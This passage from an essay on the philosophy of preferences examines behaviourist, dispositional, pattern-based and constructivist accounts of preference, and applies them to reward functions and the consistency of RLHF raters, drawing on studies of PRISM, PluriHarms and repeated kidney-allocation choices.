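Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, goes further and argues that the preferences in economic models are poor candidates for mental states. In her original version of the coffee and tea example, Thoma switches to tea before an important meeting, and her flatmate can easily explain why. But if the flatmate models the options as just "coffee" and "tea", Thoma's choices look inconsistent. A useful model has to include the meeting, and probably also how much milk is left and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

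Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to options described in such detail. She thinks people act on broader attitudes, such as liking coffee or wanting to be calm, which don't appear in the model. She concludes that the model's preferences are better understood as summaries of choices, from which the flatmate can work back to the broader attitudes. Her reading also covers habitual and impulsive choices, and even those of rats and pigeons, to which researchers have successfully applied decision theory. If she is right, we should not expect to find a value such as security among the numbers of a fitted reward function. We would have to infer it from them in a further step.

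Beck replies that mentalists can be just as general. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. On that view, Thoma's preference could be the whole process that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before meetings, even if she is unaware of most of it.

He also asks why the meeting belongs in the description of her options when many other things she believes about them don't. The obvious explanation is that the meeting matters to her. If so, her rule for describing options relies on information about her motives under a different name.

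This objection seems right about explanation but less damaging to the method. An observer could compare mornings with and without meetings and find that meetings make a difference, without knowing why. But this works only for features that have varied in the past. The observer must also limit how finely they divide the options, because if every morning's coffee is a different option, no two choices can conflict. In the first version of the rice and beans example, relabelling the goods "expensive rice" and "cheap rice" would remove the contradiction.

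### Whether a summary can explain a choice

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection that a choice can't explain itself. She argues that the objection relies on a view of explanation that behaviourists should reject. On the unificationist view, we explain something by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other things. Thoma quotes an early version of the idea from the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949: "The terrain of England really is explained by a map of England."

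A utility function that summarises a hundred shopping trips can show that a purchase which looked strange on its own is consistent with the rest. But it doesn't explain what caused any of those choices, which economists often want to know.

Beck considers two ways for a behaviourist to provide causes. Both use the idea that one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. A behaviourist might say that one choice causes another. According to a standard axiom, someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a ticket that wins a coffee if a coin lands heads to a ticket that wins a tea on the same flip. But suppose somebody bumps a coffee drinker's arm, so that she picks up the tea by accident. The bump doesn't change whatever made her reach for the coffee, so she will still want the coffee ticket. The two choices go together because they have a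 common cause, which is what mentalists mean by the preference.

The other way is to say that the situation causes the choice. Beck accepts this, but he thinks the situation will often have to include psychology. In Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, people follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect the same of them. A behaviourist can restate this as a link between situations and choices, but only by counting people's expectations as part of the situation. Beck argues that this gives up the original aim of avoiding psychology. This would be less of a problem for Thoma, because her view already allows beliefs.

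Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, argues that preferences in the behavioural sense can give good causal explanations when different underlying processes could produce the same pattern. They can also do so when we cannot separate the person's own preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, and when that environment is an important cause. One example might be clicks on whatever a news feed shows first. The pattern is real and useful for prediction, but it comes partly from the feed, so it does not describe the reader alone.

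### What counts as an artefact on this view

For a behaviourist, whether an inferred preference is real depends on how accurately it summarises people's choices and whether it extends to new ones. A mentalist would say that drivers had no special liking for the road in Nottingham that received a large reward because of a map error. A behaviourist would say that drivers do use the road, and that the reward helps to predict this. But if somebody corrected the map and left the reward in place, the system would probably favour the road too strongly. The behaviourist could then call the reward an artefact without mentioning anyone's state of mind.

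The rice and beans example suggests another test for artefacts. If several utility functions fit all the choices equally well, only what they have in common describes the buyer. The three functions in the table agree on what the buyer would take on the first two days, but they don't all rank the two baskets the same way, so those rankings are artefacts. Likewise, if two reward models fit the raters' verdicts equally well but disagree about an answer nobody has rated, the verdicts alone don't show which model is right.

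Data can contradict Samuelson's approach, an advantage that AI developers have mostly given up. Crawford and De Rock contrast his approach with ordinary econometrics, where analysts add random errors until the model can fit any set of observations. The softmax rule is a model of that kind. Given the original, inconsistent purchases of rice and beans, it would still produce a utility function, with the inconsistency counted as noise. To find out whether a person has a stable ranking at all, developers have to run a separate test.

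### Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences as a goal

Even an accurate summary of people's choices may be a poor guide to what an AI system should do. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, considers this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which compares six possible goals for AI systems. He sees some advantages in a system that does what a person's behaviour reveals they prefer. It could respond to new situations without waiting for instructions, and it would use data that it can obtain.

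His practical objections are that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that people's choices provide reliable information only about situations they encounter. Emergencies are rare, so they provide few choices to learn from, although they may matter more morally than many ordinary days.

He also doubts that revealed preferences have any authority. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because they are misinformed or addicted. They have preferences about how others should live, including other people's sexuality, and some want others to suffer. Following Amartya Sen, he adds that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less, so a system that gave them only what they chose would help keep them deprived.

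Most of these objections are to acting on preferences, whatever preferences are, so they apply to mentalism as well. Spite is no better a guide to action if it is a real mental state, and on Hausman's definition an addict who buys cigarettes does prefer them, all things considered.

Someone who never buys meat because they can't afford it has revealed nothing about whether they would like it. The axioms allow for this, since they compare a purchase only with what was affordable, but a system that ignored the person's budget would infer that they disliked meat. Sen's case of deprivation is harder, because the person may turn down the better option even when it becomes available. That choice is good evidence of a revealed preference, so a behaviourist who thinks something has gone wrong has to appeal to a standard other than choice.

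One response is to correct people's choices for ignorance and poor reasoning. Gabriel notes that this approach is no longer strictly empirical, because someone has to decide what correction to apply.

### Choices that nobody has observed

Emergencies also raise the question of whether the behaviourist view allows us to say anything about choices that people haven't made. Economists try to, and Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe the usual method in a passage that Beck quotes. The analyst assumes a family of utility functions that covers all the options, uses the observed choices to estimate which member fits, and then infers what people would choose elsewhere by maximising that function.

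Much of the prediction therefore comes from the chosen family of utility functions. For example, analysts often assume that if prices stay the same, people keep buying goods in the same proportions as they get richer. Crawford and De Rock explain that such assumptions can be tested separately. If someone's purchases satisfy GARP but fail the stricter test, the buyer is consistent but the family is wrong. Even a family that fits every past purchase can predict wrongly in a new situation.

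Inferring preferences from past choices may be good enough to predict what groceries someone will buy next month, but we can't use it to predict whether they would go back into a burning house for a neighbour's dog. For that, we would want to ask them or their friends. A behaviourist who thinks only that preferences are patterns in choice can use the answers to help predict the pattern, but one who also refuses all evidence except choices has almost nothing to base a prediction on.

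Suppose two people have made the swapped purchases of rice and beans. If both foods cost 1 a kilo and each person had 5 to spend, one would buy 3.5 kilos of rice and the other 1.5. Their purchases so far are identical, so an accurate summary would be the same for both. If their preferences already differ before anyone offers them those prices, the difference can't consist in the choices they have made. Thoma can accept this because she counts what people would choose as well as what they have chosen, which makes a preference partly a fact about how a person is ready to choose.

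## The view that preferences are dispositions or patterns

Philosophers call this kind of readiness a disposition. Salt in a dry jar is still soluble, because it would dissolve if put in water. A disposition need not be a state of mind. On a closely related view, a pattern in what people do is real if it helps us describe and predict their behaviour.

### Dispositions that depend on beliefs

Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, argues that preferences in economics are dispositions rather than behaviour or mental states. In his account, something has a disposition to do B in circumstances C if its causal properties make it do B when C occurs. For a preference, C includes the chooser's beliefs. For example, Tony can be disposed to choose his favourite pizzeria whenever he believes it is open, even on a night when he goes elsewhere because he thinks it is closed.

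The definition does not specify what connects the circumstances to the behaviour, which Guala calls the causal basis. Glass and china are both fragile, although they have different internal structures, and we can pack both carefully without knowing those structures. In Guala's example of a preference, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time he had a gut reaction, the second time he remembered the illness and decided not to eat the pizza, and the third time he refused out of habit. Guala counts this as one preference with three causal bases.

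Some causal bases aren't psychological at all. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates like this:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If a committee of three votes on two candidates at a time, Smith can beat Jones, Jones beat Brown and Brown beat Smith, each by two votes to one, even though no member's own preferences are circular. A car buyer can show the same circular pattern by comparing three cars two at a time and always choosing the one that is better on at least two of comfort, speed and price. We would need psychology to explain the buyer's pattern, which comes from saving mental effort, and a study of institutions to explain the committee's, which comes from following a voting rule.

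Guala thinks his account fits economists' practice better than rival accounts do, because economists apply the theory of choice to households and firms as well as to individuals. Biologists apply it to animals. Laboratory mice that have to work for different types of water show a regular demand curve, and hermit crabs given electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. The account also fits prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and losses matter more to them than gains of the same size. Guala points out that the psychology explains why people's preferences have this shape. Economists still use those preferences to predict choices.

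Guala (2012) argued in *Are preferences for real?* that common-sense realism about preferences tends to turn into behaviourism, and so has to deny that preferences cause anything. He has since changed his mind and now treats preferences as real and causally effective.

Hausman concedes that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, so his own mentalist account covers only human preferences. This concession is limited, because he also says that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is a mentalist preference. Guala sees no reason to deny that Tony's dislike of pepperoni is psychological. So in the case of individual people, much of the disagreement between Hausman and Guala is about which states to call mental.

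The difference is larger for groups. When developers fit a reward model to the verdicts of many raters, a mentalist may find that the model represents nobody's preference. On Guala's view, it could still represent a real disposition of the group, produced partly by the company's rules for combining verdicts.

### Clarke's problem for functionalists

As Beck pointed out, mentalists can match this generality by becoming functionalists and defining a mental state by what it does. In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke argues that this leaves very little difference between a mental state and a disposition. He imagines a listener, Eve, who gets a utility of 100 from hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 from a Beyoncé song. A functionalist takes these numbers to describe states of Eve that are influenced by her circumstances and lead to her choices, wherever those states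 are in her brain.

Clarke asks what the functionalist's claim adds to a list of the choices Eve would make in each set of circumstances. Her circumstances can affect her choices only through her brain, so if the list is correct, some brain state must link her circumstances to her choice in every case. We can collect all the brain states that occur when her utility for Aerosmith is supposed to be 100 and label them "utility of 100". The functionalist's claim is then true whenever the list is correct, unless we restrict what counts as a genuine variable.

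One restriction would be that a genuine variable must be located in a particular part of the brain, but functionalists wanted to avoid such risky claims about anatomy. A milder restriction is that it must be possible, at least in principle, to change the variable. Clarke says this commits functionalists to the view that people's rankings are extremely malleable. There would have to be some way to make a shopper like 100 apples best, followed by two, three, none, one and finally 99. A functionalist could reply that a genuine variable need not be able to take every value. That seems reasonable, but they would then have to say which values are possible.

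Clarke advises researchers to decide what they are claiming before they decide what counts as evidence. If they claim that Eve's preference for Aerosmith also affects her emotions, her report that she wasn't disappointed to miss the song is direct evidence against that claim. If they claim only to predict her choices, the report matters only if it helps them do that.

### Dennett's real patterns

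The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more interested in how much we gain by attributing preferences to people than in where those preferences are located. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, making five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only a few dots are the wrong colour, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits.

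Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The saving shrinks as the exceptions increase. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong at random, even the best code needs on average about this many bits to specify which ones:

900 × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

Identifying the wrong dots takes about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. When half are wrong, it takes the full 900, so describing the data as bars saves nothing and the bars are no longer a real pattern in the data.

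We can apply the same test to the two people who choose coffee 75% of the time. Listing 400 drinks takes 400 bits. For the erratic drinker, using the 75% figure reduces this to about 325. For the one who always has tea in the evening, a record that includes the time of day allows a much better description, because "tea in the evening, otherwise coffee" covers all 400 drinks. The 75% figure describes a real pattern in both people's choices, but it misses most of the pattern in the second person's.

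Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in this way. We can use them to predict behaviour without tracing nerve signals, as in Dietrich and List's example of the cat. Astrology also offers an elaborate set of patterns, but Dennett points out that no one has ever got rich by betting on them.

Dennett contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches structures in the brain. Dennett replies with a second set of pictures. He began with dots scattered thickly around five positions and thinly between them, then repeatedly picked small groups of dots and changed each group to its majority colour. Sharp bars gradually appeared, although no step used a rule for drawing bars. By the same reasoning, a person could behave as though they had a neat ranking of options without having one in their brain.

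### Two real patterns in the same behaviour

Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree and predict her behaviour well, but not perfectly. Each observer expects some errors and treats them as noise. When the two disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a pattern in who is right that would help them improve their interpretation.

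The disagreements can be serious. Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, that doesn't show that Brown understood her better, according to Dennett. Brown has been wrong about other things, such as whether she would order steak or lobster, and dismissed those errors as noise. Jones is equally entitled to dismiss this error as noise. Someone who examined Ella's brain might have predicted the decision, but both observers had chosen to leave out that level of detail because it was too laborious to use.

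If Fodor were right, one interpretation could match the structures in Ella's brain better than the other, which would make it the correct one. Dennett thinks there may be no such structures. In that case both patterns are real, and no further fact makes one of them the correct account of what Ella wants. He still thinks we can reject interpretations that can be defended only with more and more far-fetched excuses.

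The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, mentions a mathematical result that might limit this freedom. In 2001 Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved that the simplest model that predicts a process as well as possible is unique, apart from negligible cases. The review doesn't settle what this means for Dennett. I think his example still holds, because Brown and Jones have both given up some predictive accuracy for something easier to use. Developers who fit reward functions to limited data are usually in the same position.

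### What a psychological test measures

Psychologists have a similar debate about questionnaire scores. People who agree with "I would make a good military leader" also tend to agree with "I try to control others". A factor model accounts for this with a latent variable, which a psychologist might call dominance. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, distinguish three views of such a variable. A realist thinks dominance exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist thinks it is a construction of the human mind and need not exist apart from the measuring. An operationalist thinks it is only a weighted sum of the answers.

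Borsboom and colleagues argue that only realism makes sense of what psychologists do with the models. If the variable were just a sum of answers, two tests with different questions would always measure different things, and psychologists could not compare people who had answered different questions. They also say that a test can rank John above Jane by mistake, which is possible only if John and Jane have true positions that the ranking does not match.

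This argument concerns what the models assume, and a model can fit well even when its assumption is false. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the results as answers to test questions. The results fitted a standard model of ability perfectly, though nobody has an ability to toss heads. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), the same three psychologists therefore set a stricter standard than good fit, holding that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

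Observed items can also cause the variable that researchers infer from them. A researcher may combine income, education and neighbourhood into a score for socioeconomic status, but a pay rise increases someone's status rather than resulting from it. *New paper*, a blog post by Fried about psychological constructs, describes another kind of model, in which the observed items cause one another and there is no latent variable. For example, someone who buys a house may need insurance and a steady salary to keep the mortgage. An AI system could infer from these choices that the person values security, even though buying the house is enough to explain the insurance and the job.

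### Differences between people and causes within a person

Even if an attribute does explain why people differ, it may not explain what any one of them does. Suppose three people put money into insurance and savings over two months:

| | January: insurance | January: savings | February: insurance | February: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 110 | 110 | 90 |
| Ben | 190 | 210 | 210 | 190 |
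| Cleo | 290 | 310 | 310 | 290 |

In each month, those of the three people who spend more on insurance also save more. A single latent variable, which an analyst might call "security", accounts for the differences between them. But each person saves less in the month when they spend more on insurance. If changes in a person's concern for security were driving both amounts, we would expect them to rise and fall together. The three people may differ only in how much money they have.

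Borsboom and colleagues use Albert Einstein as an example. A model fitted to many people's test scores supports the claim that a less intelligent person taking the test in Einstein's place would have scored lower. It does not support the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, which is about causes within him. For height, the two kinds of claim are equivalent, since Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown that they are equivalent for intelligence. A model that fits a population may not fit most of its members, so researchers who want to know what happens within people have to follow individuals over time.

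A person's score may be partly a fact about other people. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, explains that John's score of 1 on a standard scale of intelligence means only that 84% of the population are below him. If the population's average rose by enough, his score would fall to 0 without any change in him. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali, who won the 2014 Tour de France, could have finished second by riding more slowly or because somebody else rode faster. Borsboom accepts that such relative positions can have causes and effects, but finds them an unsatisfying way to understand intelligence or personality, because psychologists usually want to know about processes within people.

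Pooled reward models have the same weakness. If three raters always favour an answer and one never does, the fitted score difference is 1.10. Adding two more raters who never favour it reduces the difference to zero, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Testing a fitted reward function

The road in Nottingham that received a large reward because of a map error is a useful test case for these accounts. Each suggests a different observation that would show the reward doesn't reflect a real preference for the road.

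| Account | The reward is a real preference if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Guala | Drivers are disposed to favour the road when they believe it is open | They won't accept even a slightly longer journey to use it |
| Functionalism | Some state of the drivers has the causes and effects of liking the road | They don't mind at all when roadworks send them another way |
| Dennett | It helps to describe past trips briefly and to predict new ones | The system predicts new trips equally well without it |
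| Borsboom and colleagues | Differences in how much drivers like the road cause differences in how often they use it | It disappears when engineers correct the map and refit the function, though drivers' tastes haven't changed |

The reward probably passes Dennett's test, at least while the map is wrong, and fails the other three. The pattern is real, but it involves the drivers, the gate and the faulty map, and we can't use Dennett's test to work out how much of it belongs to the drivers.

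It is less clear whether the whole reward function is compact enough to meet Dennett's standard. It has more than three numbers for every trip used to fit it. Unless most of them are close to zero and can be left out, a list of the turns in those trips might be shorter. The reward function does predict routes better than the hand-tuned baseline. I think that test is more important, because a very short description can fit someone's behaviour while attributing absurd values to them.

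Guala's test is the easiest to carry out, because an economist only has to raise the price of something, or make it slower to get, and see whether people respond in a regular way. If someone would buy the same amount of cocaine at any price, Guala says that the theory of choice doesn't apply to the habit, though he notes that even addicts rarely behave like this. But a shopping app that recorded only that person's purchases would infer a very strong preference.

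### Does reality then depend on the observer?

A mentalist may object that Dennett has made reality a matter of degree. I don't find this worrying, because a description either is shorter than the list or isn't, even though some are much shorter than others.

The observer's interests are a more serious problem. Dennett says that the choice between two real patterns is up to the observer, who may prefer a simple pattern with many errors or a complicated one with fewer. But observers can't make a pattern real just by wanting it, since Jones would lose his bets if his interpretation of Ella were an illusion.

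McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks Dennett can't keep even this limit. Any set of measurements is the sum of any pattern we like and the noise left over. Oceanographers find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level, including a bulge at the equator caused by the earth's rotation and much smaller variations caused by tides and currents. McAllister argues that successful prediction shows only how much noise comes with a pattern, and that any cut-off for acceptable noise is the observer's choice. Whether a pattern shortens the description of the measurements also depends on how much noise other causes happen to add. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

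The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross had tried to prevent this by adding a condition to Dennett's. Roughly, a pattern isn't real if a more economical one could predict just as much. McAllister objects that this allows only one real pattern in each set of data, and there is no reason to expect the data to have only one cause.

His point about noise is good. Someone may care about security even though price and habit determine most of what they buy, so a search for compact patterns could miss that value entirely. His conclusion is less convincing, because predicting better than chance is not an arbitrary cut-off. The conclusion also wouldn't help us interpret a reward function. Even if every number in the function has some cause, we want to know which numbers describe the drivers, and in Nottingham the cause was an error in the map.

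Even without McAllister's conclusion, Dennett's position leaves a practical difficulty. Suppose two career apps have predicted a freelance designer's decisions equally well. One models her as someone who values independence and occasionally gets nervous about money, and the other as someone who values security and occasionally gets restless. They agree about most of her decisions, but only one recommends that she take a permanent job. If Dennett is right, there may be no fact about which app describes her correctly, and the advice she gets will depend on which one she uses.

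## The view that people often build preferences when asked

The two career apps may disagree because the designer has no settled ranking of independence and security. Perhaps she works one out only when a job offer arrives, and the answer depends on whether she has just paid her rent or argued with a client. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build their answers from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than already having a complete ranking for a researcher to uncover.

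The view allows that some preferences exist before anyone asks. Someone with a peanut allergy, for example, doesn't have to construct a preference for the nut-free meal. The disagreement is about how many of the rankings in a fitted model reflect existing preferences like this one, especially when the questions are moral or political.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If a preference exists before the question, different ways of asking should reveal the same one. In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described cases where this fails, which psychologists call preference reversals. People choose one option over another, but put a higher number on the option they rejected. A typical demonstration uses two bets, such as these:

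| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 90% | £10 | £9 |
| Riskier | 10% | £90 | £9 |

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet, but says they would sell it for £8 and would want £15 for the riskier one. No single ranking can produce both answers if the person prefers more money to less. The prices imply that the riskier bet is better, since it is as good as £15 and the safer one only as good as £8, but the choice implies the opposite. In principle, a trader could sell this person the riskier bet for £15, swap it for the safer one, buy that back for £8 and keep the £7 difference.

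An analyst who fitted a utility function to this person's choices would rank the safer bet higher, while one who fitted it to the prices they named would rank the riskier bet higher. More answers of the same kind would only make each analyst more confident in their own ranking. A common explanation is that choosing makes people think about their chance of winning, while naming a price makes them think about the size of the prize. If so, this person cares about both, and the form of the question determines how much each one counts.

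A mentalist could reply that the person does have a ranking and that one of the methods measures it badly. For example, the prices might misrepresent the ranking because people are used to asking a high price when they sell something. That is possible, but we would need some reason, apart from the answers themselves, to trust one method over the other.

Rewording a question can have a similar effect. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classic example in which people choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

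### Answers from people with no opinion

Some people may answer without even constructing a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Many seemed to answer almost at random, and he concluded that they had no opinion on the matter. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

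Unstable answers don't prove that anyone lacks an opinion, though. Suppose 68% of people give the same yes-or-no answer on two occasions. This could happen if 36% have a firm opinion and the other 64% guess, because half of the guessers will repeat themselves by chance. It could also happen if each person leans towards one answer and gives it 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. These populations would look the same after two rounds of questions but not after ten, when about 36% of the first and 11% of the second would have given the same answer every time.

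Survey designers can also offer a "don't know" option. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding this option greatly changes the spread of answers. Without it, a forced choice can produce a ranking that few people hold.

On moral questions, people may also firmly believe that neither option should have priority. Suppose 100 people must choose whether a 30-year-old or a 60-year-old gets a kidney. Seventy of them think only a lottery would be fair, but they have to pick someone, and 50 of them pick the younger patient because age is the only difference they can see. The other 30 do have a ranking, and 25 of them favour the younger patient. From the total of 75 to 25, a developer might conclude that the public favours the young by three to one, even though most people would have chosen "treat them equally" if that had been an option.

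Developers build models from answers like these. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues mention the Moral Machine, a large collection of answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. Other researchers have used it to model moral reasoning. Respondents had to choose between two outcomes, so a model fitted to their choices can't distinguish someone who favours one group from someone who would rather the car ignored the difference.

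### Four kinds of answer in AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers who use RLHF have spent years on how to combine people's ratings and very little time on whether the ratings express preferences. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | How it arises | What it reveals about the rater's values | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Nothing | Leave it out or give it less weight |
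| Constructed preference | The rater builds an answer from whatever stands out | Something, but it may not carry over to other settings | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task or isn't paying attention | Nothing | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | The most | Train on it |

A single rating doesn't show which kind it is, so the researchers propose asking again under different conditions. A developer can repeat an item weeks later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or compare the rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value. The researchers treat answers that change over time as a sign of a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference.

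For yes-or-no verdicts, the basic score is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same answer both times. Someone who answers at random will score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, the researchers count two ratings as the same if they are within 15 points of each other. They estimate that a basic check, adding 500 repeats to a job of 10,000 ratings, would raise the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

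### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Few existing datasets contain repeated items, so the researchers used two that come close. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. The researchers found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those had the same prompt and reply word for word. In the others, the rater may have had good reason to prefer one reply.

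The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were the same each time. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one in which a person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's question. The last case was a genuine but unsettled preference about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

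We can't use these figures to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also relied on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. But the rater who gave the greeting a 10 might have just seen a friendlier one from another chatbot. That would be hidden context, like the time of day for the coffee drinker who always has tea in the evening.

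### Two wordings of the same request

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests differed only in wording.

| Subject of both requests | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
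| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

One rater scored the first reactor request at 100 and the second at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as direct evidence that raters build their judgements from surface features such as technical terms.

For the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the mean moved by only about one point, so the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. That looks more like ordinary variation than an effect of the wording. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so we can't say how much scores would have varied without rewording. The reactor is a better example of a wording effect, because the mean fell by 15 points. But a careful rater might think the first reactor request is worse because only that one mentions "ignoring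 alarms".

In four other pairs, one researcher decided in advance which request was more harmful. Raters clearly reversed this order in 7.9% of cases, which the paper treats as likely non-attitudes. For instance, one rater gave a question about self-injury a higher harm score when the writer claimed to want to avoid the risks, though the rater may have distrusted that explanation. The paper accepts that some of these ratings could come from unusual values.

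### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

According to the paper, removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moves the average rating by over 13 points. If that is right, developers' choice of which raters to trust would affect what their models treat as harmful.

The researchers sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

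inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from the same number of their scores picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores requests on the same theme alike. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not just random error, because less consistent raters also tend to be more lenient.

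However, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. To count reversed verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests and panels of less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

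The ratio is also a problem because the requests within a theme differ. Suppose two people rate five requests about self-harm, three for safety advice and two for methods. One thinks a chatbot should avoid the subject and gives all five about 95. The other gives the requests for safety advice about 10 and the requests for methods about 95. If their scores vary equally overall, the second rater has the higher ratio and counts as less consistent, despite applying a sensible distinction every time. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured consistency.

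A developer who used this ratio to remove raters could make a model stricter while believing they had only removed noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve reward models. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

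### What raters mean by "helpful"

A rater can pass every consistency test and still mislead a developer. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their elderly father keeps falling. One reply lists local services, and another sympathises and asks how the family is coping. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will always pick the list, and one who takes it to mean supportive will always pick the sympathetic reply. A third rater might want instructions to act on straight away.

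If two groups understand a question differently, the difference between their scores doesn't show how far they differ on the attribute the question is meant to measure. Psychologists call this problem measurement non-invariance. A question is invariant between two groups if people with the same level of the attribute are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to.

These raters might agree completely about which reply is more informative and which is kinder. A reward model fitted to their verdicts would still record a disagreement about values, and the developer might respond by giving each group its own chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues say it would be better to fix the question, for example by asking separately whether a reply is accurate and whether it is complete. To detect the problem, developers need to interview raters about how they interpret the criteria, or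 test statistically whether a question works differently for different groups.

### Asking the same moral question again

Moral choices are a fairer test of the constructive view than greetings, because people plausibly care about them. Keswani and colleagues asked 404 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. Everyone completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them.

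On average, people changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, a smaller group answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks and changed their answers on controversial cases about 10–18% of the time.

The larger study measured how often each person departed from their own more common answer. Someone who guessed every time would do so only about 34% of the time over six showings, and about 38% over ten, because one option usually gets ahead by chance. The study's averages were well below these figures, even for the hardest comparisons, so most people were probably not guessing, though an average could hide a few who were.

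Answers changed more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. But the softmax rule predicts the same pattern for someone whose preferences never change, because noise reverses close choices most easily. The pattern therefore fits stable preferences with noise at least as well as it fits preferences built when asked.

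Other results suggest that some people did change how they decided. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. One group relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they really thought, or getting tired. An AI system should follow their later choices if they were learning, but their earlier ones if they were tired. The researchers say it's impossible to tell which from choices alone.

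When the researchers trained a model of each person to predict their choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision methods were both unstable than for people whose answers and methods were both stable.

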